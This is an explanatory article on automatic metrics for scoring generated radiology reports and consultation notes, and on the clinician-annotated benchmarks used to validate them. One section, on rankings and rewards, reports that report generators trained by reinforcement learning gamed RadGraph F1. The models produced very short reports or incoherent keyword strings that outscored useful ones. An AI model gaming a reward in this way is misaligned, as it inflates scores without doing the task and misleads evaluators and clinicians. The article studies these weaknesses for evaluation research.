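# Scoring generated medical text with clinical knowledge: term matching, its limits, and the effect of adding clinical aspects

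## Scoring generated medical text against a reference

Reference-based evaluation is the usual way to measure how well a program writes medical text. A clinician writes or approves a reference text about a patient, and the program writes a candidate text from the same X-ray, conversation or hospital record. A metric, which is an automatic procedure, compares the two and returns a score. Developers borrowed the method from machine translation and summarisation. It is harder to apply to medical text because one changed word can reverse a diagnosis, and two clinicians can record the same finding in sentences that share no words.

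Most of the research concerns radiology reports. A report generator takes images and writes the Findings section, which lists what the images show, and the Impression, which gives the conclusion. In *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) described RRG24, a competition on this task. They noted that most studies use chest X-rays, mainly because the public collections of reports are for those images. Research on other scans is growing; for example, *ViBMR* (2026) covers brain MRI reports in Vietnamese.

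Clinics already use AI scribes, programs that write consultation notes from a conversation between doctor and patient. The standard public test for such programs is *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which contains 207 simulated visits, each with one note. It was still the largest public benchmark of its type in September 2026, according to *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026). *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison by Lukac and colleagues in which two scribes kept producing clinically significant inaccuracies.

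Discharge summaries are the hardest of these documents to reconstruct because the writer has to condense a whole hospital stay. In "Discharge Me!", the other half of the competition that Xu and colleagues ran, teams generated the Brief Hospital Course section, which describes the stay for other clinicians, and the Discharge Instructions section, which explains what the patient should do next.

### What the reference can and cannot settle

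Each case in these benchmarks normally has a single reference, so the score measures closeness to one clinician's choices as well as correctness. Those choices matter more when the writer has to leave more out. The ACI-BENCH notes contain about one word for every 2.5 spoken. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* also uses a private set of rehabilitation sessions, where the ratio is one to thirteen and two good therapists could easily keep different details.

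A reference can also contain information that is missing from the program's input. The original ACI-BENCH notes included vital signs and phrases such as "All questions were answered" that had no basis in the conversations. Yim and colleagues had annotators mark such passages and then deleted them, which partly explains why the benchmark's notes are shorter than real ones (492 tokens, or words and pieces of words, against 683 in a sample of real family-medicine notes). Discharge summaries have the same problem. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Ando and colleagues, who traced a significant portion of the summaries' content to sources outside the inpatient record, such as referral letters and the writer's own expertise.

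### Precision, recall and F1

Nearly all the metrics use the same three counts. Suppose the reference report mentions an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) and an old rib fracture. The candidate mentions the enlarged heart, the effusion and a pneumonia. The enlarged heart and the effusion match, so they are true positives (TP). The pneumonia is a false positive (FP), and the pneumothorax and the fracture are false negatives (FN).

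Precision is the share of the candidate's findings that the reference confirms, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the reference's findings that the candidate contains, 2 of 4, or 0.50. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57

For each report, *ViBMR* applies this formula to sets of labels such as region, side of the body and abnormal finding, then averages the results across reports. Other metrics count words, dictionary identifiers or links in a graph.

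The formula gives every unit the same weight, regardless of how much harm its omission could cause. Adding either the rib fracture or the pneumothorax to the candidate above would raise F1 to 0.75, although only missing the pneumothorax could kill the patient. Some metrics add weights to correct this.

### BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore

BLEU comes from machine translation and is essentially a precision. It measures the fraction of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, and each n-gram in the reference can match only once. The common version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n-grams of one to four words. A very short candidate could reach high precision by including only words likely to match, so BLEU multiplies the result by a penalty when the candidate is shorter than the reference.

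ROUGE-L comes from summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision. Papers usually report the F1.

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, motivated it with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", since the wrong sentence repeats two words and the right one repeats only the last. Their method runs both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector, or embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. It then works as follows:

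1. Compute the cosine similarity (closeness of direction, at most 1) between every reference token and every candidate token.
2. For each reference token, keep its best match in the candidate. The average of these is the recall.
3. For each candidate token, keep its best match in the reference. The average of these is the precision.
4. Combine the two into an F1.

Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling that sets the typical score of two unrelated sentences to zero. They also offer a weighting that makes rare words count for more. This weighting is sensible for translation but risky for radiology, because "no" is often the most important word in a report, yet it occurs in so many reports that its weight would fall towards zero.

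Long notes are also a problem for BERTScore. Standard BERT models accept at most 512 tokens, and a reference note and a candidate together usually exceed that, so Yim and colleagues could apply BERTScore only to separate parts of a note. Earlier studies had also used different versions of BERTScore, which made their scores inconsistent, so Xu and colleagues ran all entries through one script.

### Two pairs that word overlap gets wrong

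Take "no pneumothorax" as the reference and "pneumothorax" as the candidate. The meaning is opposite, and ROUGE-L is 0.67. Now take "heart is mildly enlarged" and "mild cardiomegaly", cardiomegaly being the medical word for an enlarged heart. The meaning is the same, and ROUGE-L is zero, since even "mildly" and "mild" are different strings. Real reports surround such phrases with routine sentences, and these raise both scores without correcting their order. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the arithmetic gives:

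| Reference | Candidate | Clinical meaning | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lungs are clear. There is no pneumothorax. | The lungs are clear. There is pneumothorax. | Reversed | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| The lungs are clear. Heart is mildly enlarged. | The lungs are clear. Mild cardiomegaly. | Unchanged | 0.57 | 0.36 |

Researchers who use these metrics acknowledge both failures. *DiffVP* (2026) warns that CT reports with opposite diagnostic meanings may score alike, and *RadEval* (2025) notes that n-gram metrics underrate reports whose wording differs from the reference. Both problems are at least as serious for consultation notes, because writing one involves rewording what the patient says. In an example from *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a "burning chest sensation" may become "heartburn" or, by inference, "gastroesophageal reflux disease".

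BERTScore handles the second pair better than BLEU does because its vectors can place related words near each other, but it helps less with the first. In examples from the developer Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the non-answer "Cannot be determined from this image." received a BERTScore of about 0.81, comparable to fully correct reports, and a right and a wrong report on the same study could score within 0.01 to 0.09 of each other. Harrison.ai picked these few cases to argue for its own scoring method, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

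### Discrimination and robustness

A clinical metric therefore has to meet two requirements, which *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out for radiology. Discrimination means giving a clearly lower score when the candidate contains a clinically significant error, one that could change diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. Robustness means keeping the score the same when the texts differ only in ways that do not affect care. The pneumothorax pair tests discrimination and the enlarged-heart pair tests robustness.

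A metric should tolerate harmless differences and catch errors. Either is trivial alone, since a metric that returned 1 for every pair would be perfectly robust, and one that returned 0 for anything but an exact copy would catch every error. String comparison cannot do both, even in principle. In one example from Li and colleagues, a 3-cm lung mass becomes an 8-cm mass, which could change the patient's treatment. In another, a breathing tube "within 1 cm" of the point where the windpipe divides becomes a tube "within 0.9 cm" of it, which changes nothing. Both edits replace one number with another, so telling them apart takes knowledge of what clinicians do with the measurement. Even radiologists who count errors in the same reports often disagree about which ones are significant.

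### Rankings and rewards

Public leaderboards use these scores to rank systems. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ranks chest X-ray systems with eight metrics, on a test set of 10,000 studies and three public datasets. The choice of metric can determine the order. In RRG24, Xu and colleagues ranked eight teams by the plain average of BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two radiology metrics, CheXbert F1 (agreement on a fixed list of diagnoses) and RadGraph F1 (agreement on extracted body parts and observations). On the Findings section, e-Health CSIRO won with 35.56 against 35.08 for MAIRA, although MAIRA was ahead on three of the five metrics. Most of CSIRO's lead came from RadGraph F1, 28.67 against 25.48, and CSIRO had used RadGraph as the reward in training. Without that metric, MAIRA would have the higher average, 37.48 to 37.28. CSIRO's win may still be deserved, since it also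 scored higher on GREEN, a language-model judge that the organisers ran afterwards on the top two teams.

On consultation notes, the ranking of models reverses more sharply between metrics. Yim and colleagues found that a BART model (a small, older language model) fine-tuned on their notes scored higher than GPT-4 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE (53.46 to 51.76), but lower on MEDCON, which compares medical concepts (48.23 to 57.78). They attribute BART's high ROUGE scores to the model having learned the benchmark's section headers and stock phrases for a normal physical examination.

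Crude scores can still be informative when averaged over many texts. "Discharge Me!" used eight metrics, most of them general-purpose, and when six clinicians reviewed the top six teams, their overall ranking matched the automatic one exactly. But six systems that differ visibly in quality are easy to rank, and ranking systems correctly does not imply that the score of any single summary is reliable.

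A metric's flaws matter more when developers train on it. In reinforcement learning, a program writes candidate texts, the metric scores each against the reference, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The program can therefore learn to raise its score without writing better text. Developers already train this way. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), for example, describes a system with rewards from both CheXbert and RadGraph. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards on chest X-ray reports. Training on RadGraph F1 improved RadGraph F1 but no other metric, and the reports became very short. Training on any of the other three rewards improved every metric. These were BERTScore, GLEU (a relative of BLEU) and RadCliQ (a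 composite score for radiology).

*REVA-PO* (2026) documents a different exploit of RadGraph F1, in which an incoherent string of frequent medical keywords outscored a more useful report. Models trained on BLEU-4 did better on the other measures, apparently because matching runs of words keeps sentences intact. A metric with medical knowledge is therefore not necessarily a safer reward, though CSIRO's result suggests that RadGraph can work when training includes other safeguards, such as the term CSIRO added to discourage the model from falling back on common phrases.

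### Where medical knowledge enters

Metrics that use medical knowledge change the units being compared, the rule for matching them, or both. MEDCON looks phrases up in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US compendium of medical vocabularies that gives synonyms a shared identifier, and computes F1 over the identifiers. CheXbert marks each of 14 chest conditions as present, absent or uncertain in both texts, and the score measures how well the marks agree, ignoring most of the wording. Entity graphs such as RadGraph's record body parts, observations and the relations between them. RaTEScore uses medical embeddings to match more loosely. *EditGRPO* (2025) describes it as inspired by RadGraph but less sensitive to phrasing, because it compares entities by cosine similarity. GREEN uses a language model to compare both texts and list the candidate's errors, then derives a score from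 the list. Developers now tend to report several of these metrics alongside the older ones. For example, *CCS* (2026) reports BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore with four radiology-specific scores.

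## How clinicians' judgement is turned into numbers

A metric is useful if it ranks texts roughly as clinicians would, and checking this requires clinicians' judgements expressed as numbers. These are expensive to collect. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* reviews 14 report generators, and clinicians had assessed the output of only four. Most researchers therefore test metrics on a few public benchmarks, in which clinicians have already judged a fixed set of candidate texts. Depending on the benchmark, the clinicians count errors, grade the text or correct it, and these methods measure slightly different things.

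### Counting errors

Developers of radiology metrics rely mostly on ReXVal, a set of chest X-ray reports that Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) released as *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They drew 50 studies at random from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, and paired each reference report with four candidates. The candidates are real reports about other patients, not generated text, and each scored highest against the reference on one of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 or a similarity score based on CheXbert.

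Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators of the study, compared the candidates with the reference without knowing where they came from. They counted errors in six categories:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

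The radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors separately in each of six categories, so each radiologist entered twelve numbers per candidate. Researchers usually average these counts over the radiologists and add them up across the categories.

The candidate reports were chosen to be similar to the reference so that radiologists could list distinct errors. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, this also means that ReXVal contains relatively good reports. None of them were written by a current generator. Li and colleagues add that the radiologists didn't record their reasons, so readers can't tell why a radiologist considered an error significant.

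RadEvalExpert, released with the *RadEval* software, has 624 candidates from three report generators for 208 references (148 Findings sections and 60 Impressions). Radiologists counted errors in the same six categories, plus a seventh for inarticulate writing. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) report in *RadMatch*, a paper on a metric of that name, that the candidates average 3.94 significant errors each, against 1.17 in ReXVal. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* is closer to ReXVal's design, with two radiologists, eight error categories and 100 studies.

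All of these cover only chest X-rays, so Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT from 100 CT reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A language model wrote three altered copies of each report and planted up to seven errors in each copy, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists from a board-certified group of four then compared each copy with the reference, without knowing which errors had been planted. They recorded every error they found with its category, its significance and, in nearly all cases, the line where it occurred. The three copies of a report share a style and length, so they differ only in content. However, an edited copy of a good report is easier to judge than a report generated from scratch.

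### Grades and preferences

A plain error count shares F1's weakness of weighting every error equally. Splitting errors into significant and insignificant helps, but Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRIMSON* that counts may still miss what radiologists prefer, because radiologists do not weigh all types of error equally. The alternative is to ask experts for an overall verdict and let them weigh the errors themselves.

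RaTE-Eval turns clinicians' judgement into a score from 0 to 5. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) uses its 1,856 pairs of reference and candidate reports, which span nine imaging modalities and 22 parts of the body. RaTE-Eval is far broader than the chest X-ray benchmarks, but readers cannot tell from a score of 2 what was wrong with a report. To test how well language-model judges detect omissions and false findings, Bologna and colleagues had to plant errors in RaTE-Eval's reference reports themselves.

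RadPref, from Baharoon and colleagues, records radiologists' preferences between candidate reports. It has 100 chest X-ray cases, each with a reference and two candidates, and three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5. A 1 means completely wrong or clinically dangerous, a 3 partially correct with some significant errors, and a 5 clinically equivalent to the reference. A radiologist's preference is the difference between their two ratings, and a good metric's scores for the two candidates should differ by a similar amount. Since both candidates concern the same patient, the difficulty of the case largely cancels out. The radiologists also marked individual errors and their significance, so RadPref can also serve as an error-counting benchmark.

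Baharoon and colleagues describe RadPref's candidates as a random mixture of generated, retrieved and edited reports, but Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released data consists of one report by the medical model MedGemma and one by a GPT model. If Corbière and colleagues are right, a metric could do fairly well by distinguishing the two models' writing styles.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations

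To validate a metric, researchers score the candidates with it and correlate the scores with the clinicians' numbers. Suppose that radiologists find 0, 1, 2 and 7 errors in four candidates, and a metric gives them 0.80, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. The metric ranks the candidates correctly except that it swaps the middle two. The three usual correlation coefficients run from -1 to 1. All three would be negative here, because more errors should mean a lower score. Researchers normally flip the sign.

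Pearson's r measures how close the points are to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is the error count, y is the metric's score, and a bar marks the average. In the example r is 0.78 after the sign change. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks, and comes to 0.80. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of reports and asks whether the two orderings agree on which is better. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

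tau = (C − D) / (C + D) = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

If the worst report had 3 errors instead of 7, r would rise to 0.83, while rho and tau would not change because the order is the same. A few terrible reports can therefore have a large effect on r. Kendall's tau also has a simple interpretation: without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that the two orderings agree on 70% of pairs. Error counts do produce many ties, so most studies of radiology metrics use a version called tau-b:

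tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

Here T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the clinicians' counts, and T₂ the number tied only in the metric's scores.

Kendall's tau tends to be lower than the Pearson and Spearman coefficients. Bologna and colleagues note that a Pearson or Spearman correlation of about 0.7 can correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5, so comparing papers that use different coefficients can mislead.

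The result also depends on which reports are compared. Many studies pool all the candidates, and so compare a report on a nearly healthy patient with a report on a very sick one. Longer reports leave more room for error. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found that ReXVal's pooled error counts correlate with report length alone at a tau-b of 0.546, so a program that only counted words would appear to have some clinical insight. They therefore compare only candidates for the same X-ray. This choice can change the conclusion considerably. On RadEvalExpert, the RadMatch metric's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when Corbière and colleagues compared candidates only within the same imaging study.

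### Editing and marking consultation notes

For consultation notes, a more practical measure is the work a clinician has to do before a generated note is usable. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, measured it with five general practitioners and 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. The procedure for each consultation was as follows:

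1. The clinician listened to the recording and took notes.
2. The clinician corrected five notes until they were accurate and relevant, while the software recorded the time. Language models had written four of them, and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth, which carried no label.
3. The clinician listed every incorrect statement and omission, and marked an error as critical if it could lead to legal liability.

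Unlike the radiologists in ReXVal, these clinicians judged the notes against the recording, so they could also find fault with the doctor's note, which would normally serve as the reference. The doctors' notes contained 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions on average, and took 97 seconds to correct. The generated notes contained 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, and took 136 seconds.

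Some of these faults were real errors. One doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were vomiting, when only one child was. But a senior clinician found no errors in another note, where the evaluators had marked conditions that the doctor had inferred and the patient had not stated. Agreement among the five was therefore modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Krippendorff regards 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. Agreement was lower on omissions because some clinicians write down nearly everything and others only the most important facts.

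Moramarco and colleagues then averaged the five clinicians' judgements and correlated them with 18 metrics. Character edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, did at least as well as BERTScore. With the doctor's note as the reference, its Spearman correlation with editing time was 0.55, against 0.50 for BERTScore. The number of sentences in the note alone had a correlation of 0.41. Only edit distance, BERTScore and METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts related word forms and synonyms, exceeded that figure, and METEOR did so only slightly. A metric that compared medical concepts from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, reached 0.33, the same as counting shared words.

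This does not show that character edits capture clinical quality, because editing time measures how much text a clinician has to change, which is close to what edit distance calculates. Which of the two metrics ranked higher against the number of errors depended on how Moramarco and colleagues combined the available references.

The choice of reference had an even larger effect. When the reference was the clinician's corrected version of the same candidate, edit distance reached 0.78 and nearly every other metric improved. Such a reference keeps most of the candidate's wording and exists only after a clinician has corrected the candidate. Even the figures for the doctor's note probably overstate how well the metrics perform, because that note was also one of the five candidates and so matched itself perfectly.

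*MedVAL-Bench* provides a newer set of judgements on texts that include notes written from conversations. Physicians mark clinically significant factual errors in these texts by type, such as fabricated claims.

### How closely clinicians agree

If two radiologists rank the same reports differently, a metric cannot match both, so agreement between experts serves as a reference level for metrics. Corbière and colleagues give the figures below for the error-counting benchmarks, with agreement between radiologists measured as tau-b. They took the ReXVal value from the GREEN paper. A dash means that they list no value.

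| Benchmark | Errors per candidate | Share significant | Agreement, all errors | Agreement, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal (chest X-ray) | 1.64 | 71% | 0.81 | – |
| RadEvalExpert (chest X-ray) | 4.67 | 84% | – | – |
| RadPref (chest X-ray) | 2.64 | 52% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT (body CT) | 2.64 | 29% | 0.69 | 0.40 |

When Li and colleagues examined the same annotations category by category, they found much less agreement among the six radiologists than ReXVal's 0.81 suggests. They calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of radiologists and averaged the results, separately for the candidates that each of the four metrics had retrieved. The ranges below show how these averages vary across the four groups.

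| Error category | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Omitted finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | -0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | -0.03 to 0.31 |
| Comparison not in the reference | 0.12 to 0.43 | -0.06 to 0.00 |
| Missing comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | -0.03 to 0.27 |

They conclude that a high correlation with ReXVal is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable. This is a strong objection to claims about a single category, such as severity, but a weaker one to claims about total counts, because radiologists can disagree on the categories and still agree on the total.

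One reason is that each category contains very few errors. With 1.64 errors per candidate spread over twelve boxes, the average box holds 0.14, so most entries are zero and a single extra mark can shift the correlation a lot. Another is that radiologists can classify the same mistake differently. If the reference says "small left pleural effusion" and the candidate says "moderate right pleural effusion", one radiologist might record a wrong location and a wrong severity, and another a false finding and an omission. Both count two errors, but they agree on no category. The same happens when they disagree only on whether an error is significant. Finally, the differences between studies described above raise agreement on the pooled total, since all radiologists find more errors in reports on complicated cases. The two sets of figures also use different coefficients, so the gap between them is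 only approximate.

On MetricEval-BodyCT, radiologists disagreed mainly about whether errors were significant. They agreed fairly well on most categories, with a tau-b of 0.82 for hallucinated findings (ones the reference does not support), 0.66 for wrong locations and 0.58 for wrong severity. This makes sense, because a planted error is a discrete change to a familiar text, so it is easy to spot and classify. But agreement fell from 0.69 on all errors to 0.40 on significant ones.

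The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and considered only 29% of them significant, although the language model was meant to insert only significant errors. Hallucinated findings made up 57% of the total, and the radiologists rated 71% of those insignificant, often because the invented finding was benign. The model evidently applied a much broader definition of what would change a patient's care than the radiologists did.

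RadPref's much higher 0.77 on significant errors may be partly due to its method. Its radiologists labelled false and missing findings by urgency, and Corbière and colleagues counted those marked urgent or actionable as significant. Urgency labels may be easier to apply consistently than a yes-or-no judgement of significance. All three radiologists were also chest specialists.

A metric can agree with an expert more closely than experts agree with each other without being better than the experts. On MetricEval-BodyCT's significant errors, for example, RadMatch reached 0.45, against 0.40 between radiologists. The personal habits of both radiologists lower the agreement between them, whereas agreement between a metric and one radiologist is lowered only by that radiologist's habits and the metric's own mistakes.

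### Findings missing from the reference

In most of these benchmarks, clinicians judge the candidate against the reference, so omissions in the reference affect their judgements. If the reference leaves out a feeding tube that is visible on the scan and the candidate mentions it, clinicians count the tube as a false finding. If both texts leave out a small pneumothorax, nobody records an error.

RadRef, from Schwartz and colleagues, avoids this by scoring a chest X-ray report without a reference. It works through a list of 69 findings:

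1. A model that reads images estimates the probability that each finding is present. It answers both "Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?", so that a tendency to say yes cancels out. Five free descriptions of the image by another model can raise the estimate.
2. A language model marks each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned in the candidate.
3. An asserted finding earns its probability minus 0.75, a denied one earns 0.25 minus its probability, and one not mentioned earns nothing.
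4. RadRef weights the results by their relevance to the reason for the scan and by how certain the image model is, then divides by the most that a report on that X-ray could earn.

If the probability of a pleural effusion is 0.80, then before weighting, asserting it scores 0.05 and denying it scores −0.55. Leaving it out scores 0, but the effusion still counts towards the maximum possible score, so the final score is lower than if the report had asserted it.

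On ReXVal, RadRef gave distinct scores to only 61.8% of pairs. It ordered 73.1% of those pairs as the radiologists did, close to GREEN's 73.9%, although GREEN uses the reference and RadRef does not. ReXVal cannot test RadRef's main advantage because the radiologists worked from the same references.

To avoid depending on a reference report, Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists judge 200 reports directly against 100 X-rays. Half were the original radiologists' reports and half came from the generators MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. When the two readers ranked each X-ray's pair of reports by omissions, the rank correlation (tau-b) between them was only 0.39. The correlation between RadRef and the readers' average was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). Judging against the image, however, adds disagreements about what the image shows.

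RadRef also depends heavily on its image model. In a larger set of 500 studies, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below an empty report. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter image model with a 4-billion-parameter version cut agreement on ReXVal from 73.1% to 43.3%, which is worse than guessing. RadRef checks only whether a finding is present, so it does not score the side of the body, severity or change over time.

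## Matching concepts from a medical dictionary

A metric can use a medical dictionary to recognise that "shortness of breath" and "dyspnoea" refer to the same concept. The usual choice is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine started in 1986. Its core is a thesaurus that merges more than 100 vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT for clinical records and RxNorm for drugs. The thesaurus lists several million names for over a million concepts.

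Each concept in the UMLS has an identifier, the letter C followed by seven digits. "Shortness of breath" and "dyspnoea" both map to C0013404. CLEF eHealth's *Task Description*, the instructions for a competition in mapping clinical text to the UMLS, gives the example of "fall from ladder", which maps to C0337212, the concept with the preferred name "accidental fall from ladder".

The UMLS also sorts its concepts into 15 broad semantic groups. The Disorders group contains diseases, injuries and symptoms, and other groups include anatomy, drugs, procedures and occupations. A metric can use these groups to ignore terms that have little to do with the patient's health.

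### How MEDCON works

MEDCON is the best-known metric of this type for consultation notes. Yim and colleagues introduced it in the paper that released ACI-BENCH, and it works as follows:

1. Search the reference and the candidate for UMLS terms with QuickUMLS, a program that compares stretches of text with the names in the UMLS. The matching is approximate, so small differences in spelling need not prevent a match.
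2. Keep only concepts from seven semantic groups: Anatomy, Chemicals & Drugs, Device, Disorders, Genes & Molecular Sequences, Phenomena, and Physiology.
3. Reduce each text to the set of its concept identifiers, R for the reference and C for the candidate.
4. Compute F1 from the overlap of the two sets:

F1 = 2|R ∩ C| / (|R| + |C|)

Suppose the reference is "burning chest pain, denies shortness of breath" and the candidate is "heartburn, has dyspnoea". If the program treats "chest pain" as one term and finds nothing for "burning", the reference contains chest pain and dyspnoea, and the candidate contains heartburn and dyspnoea. The only identifier they share is dyspnoea, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50, even though dyspnoea is the one symptom on which the two texts contradict each other.

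Other candidates for the same reference make the problem clearer:

| Candidate | Compared with the reference | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|
| Burning chest pain, has shortness of breath | One symptom reversed | 1.00 |
| Burning chest pain | One denial missing | 0.67 |
| Heartburn, denies dyspnoea | Dyspnoea correct, chest pain reinterpreted | 0.50 |
| Heartburn, has dyspnoea | Dyspnoea reversed, chest pain reinterpreted | 0.50 |

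MEDCON still has practical advantages. It takes little compute, and a developer can list exactly which concepts are missing or extra. Unlike BERTScore, it can also score a whole note at once. In the section-by-section results of Yim and colleagues, MEDCON makes up a quarter of the final score, and the rest comes from BERTScore, the average of three ROUGE scores, and BLEURT, a language model trained to rate how similar two sentences are.

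### What the identifiers leave out

The table's result for the reversed symptom follows from MEDCON's design. In a footnote, Yim and colleagues state that MEDCON does not include assertion status, which is whether a text affirms or denies a finding. This matters because consultation notes often list symptoms that the patient does not have, such as "Denies ear pain, hearing loss, or discharge" in ACI-BENCH. A candidate that listed these as complaints would get full marks for them. MEDCON can also treat equivalent phrases as different, because some negative findings have their own identifiers. For example, "afebrile" maps to the concept for having no fever, while "no fever" maps to the concept for fever.

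The dictionary search can also miss a term. The UMLS lists "enlarged heart" as a name for cardiomegaly, but in "heart is mildly enlarged" the two words are separated. A program that only matches names as continuous text will probably find just "heart". MEDCON would therefore give little or no credit for the pair "heart is mildly enlarged" and "mild cardiomegaly", although a medical dictionary should resolve this kind of difference. Patients' own expressions are even harder to match, since few vocabularies contain phrases like "I get winded on the stairs".

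Some names have several meanings. "Cold" can be an infection, a temperature or, in capitals, an abbreviation for chronic obstructive lung disease. The UMLS keeps these ambiguities from its source vocabularies, and a program that matches only strings can't use the rest of the sentence to choose the right meaning. Yim and colleagues mention that speech recognition may also turn hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen with urine, into "high flow nephrosis". Nephrosis is a different kidney disease with its own identifier, so if a candidate copied the mistake, MEDCON would probably count one disease as missing and another as invented.

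MEDCON gives no partial credit for related concepts. If the reference has "type 2 diabetes" and the candidate has "diabetes", it counts one omission and one false finding, the same as if the candidate had "asthma". The UMLS records that type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, but MEDCON does not use such links. This could penalise a correct note in ACI-BENCH, because annotators who removed details with no basis in the conversation deliberately kept some that made a term more specific, such as "type II" after "diabetes". A program that wrote only what the doctor and patient had said would lose points.

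Repeated mentions count once, because MEDCON compares sets. Suppose the reference lists metformin among the patient's medicines and also has "stop metformin" in the plan. A candidate that copies the list but leaves out the instruction still matches on metformin.

Concept matching does not link a concept to its dose, side or date. "Metformin 500 mg" and "metformin 1000 mg" yield the same identifier. Swapping the sides in "pain in the left knee, swelling in the right knee" also leaves the identifiers unchanged. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) compares "Back pain stopped 8 days ago" with "Low back pain started 8 years ago". MEDCON would penalise the difference between back pain and low back pain, which have separate identifiers, but would ignore the more important differences between "stopped" and "started"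 and between days and years.

Finally, the seven groups exclude procedures such as scans, operations and physiotherapy, which have their own group in the UMLS (listed in the software library medkit). Procedures make up a large part of the plan in a consultation note, so a candidate could omit a referral for a shoulder MRI with little effect on its score.

A result from Yim and colleagues shows how far these gaps can distort a comparison of systems. As a baseline, they submitted the complete transcript of each conversation as the note. It scored 55.65 on MEDCON, well above their best fine-tuned model (48.23) and close to GPT-4 (57.78). ROUGE-L separated the transcripts from GPT-4's notes much more clearly (30.61 against 45.97). The transcripts were about two and a half times as long as the notes, but a long conversation about a few problems mostly repeats the same concepts, and MEDCON does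 not penalize repetition. The benchmark also favors the transcripts because annotators had removed from the reference notes most of what the conversations did not support.

Another baseline was a note about a different patient, the one whose conversation shared the most UMLS concepts with the current patient's conversation. It had a MEDCON score of 33.30, higher than all four fine-tuned versions of LED, a language model for long documents.

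### FORTE

A metric can also use a short list of keywords instead of a large dictionary. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Framework for Multimodal Large Language Models*, proposed Feature-Oriented Radiology Task Evaluation (FORTE) for brain CT reports. They had trained a report generator, BrainGPT, on scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease at a hospital in Taipei. FORTE sorts keywords into four categories:

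- degree: size and intensity, such as "mild" or "moderate"
- landmark: location and anatomy, such as "frontal" or "thalamus"
- feature: the main abnormalities, such as "haemorrhage" or "swelling"
- impression: the diagnosis, such as "hydrocephalus" or "subdural hematoma"

The list includes synonyms, so "dilated", "widening" and "enlarged", for example, count as one keyword. FORTE finds the keywords in both reports, computes an F1 for each of the four categories, and averages them for an overall score. The category scores can show developers, for instance, that a generator names the right diagnoses but gets locations wrong, which MEDCON's single score can't.

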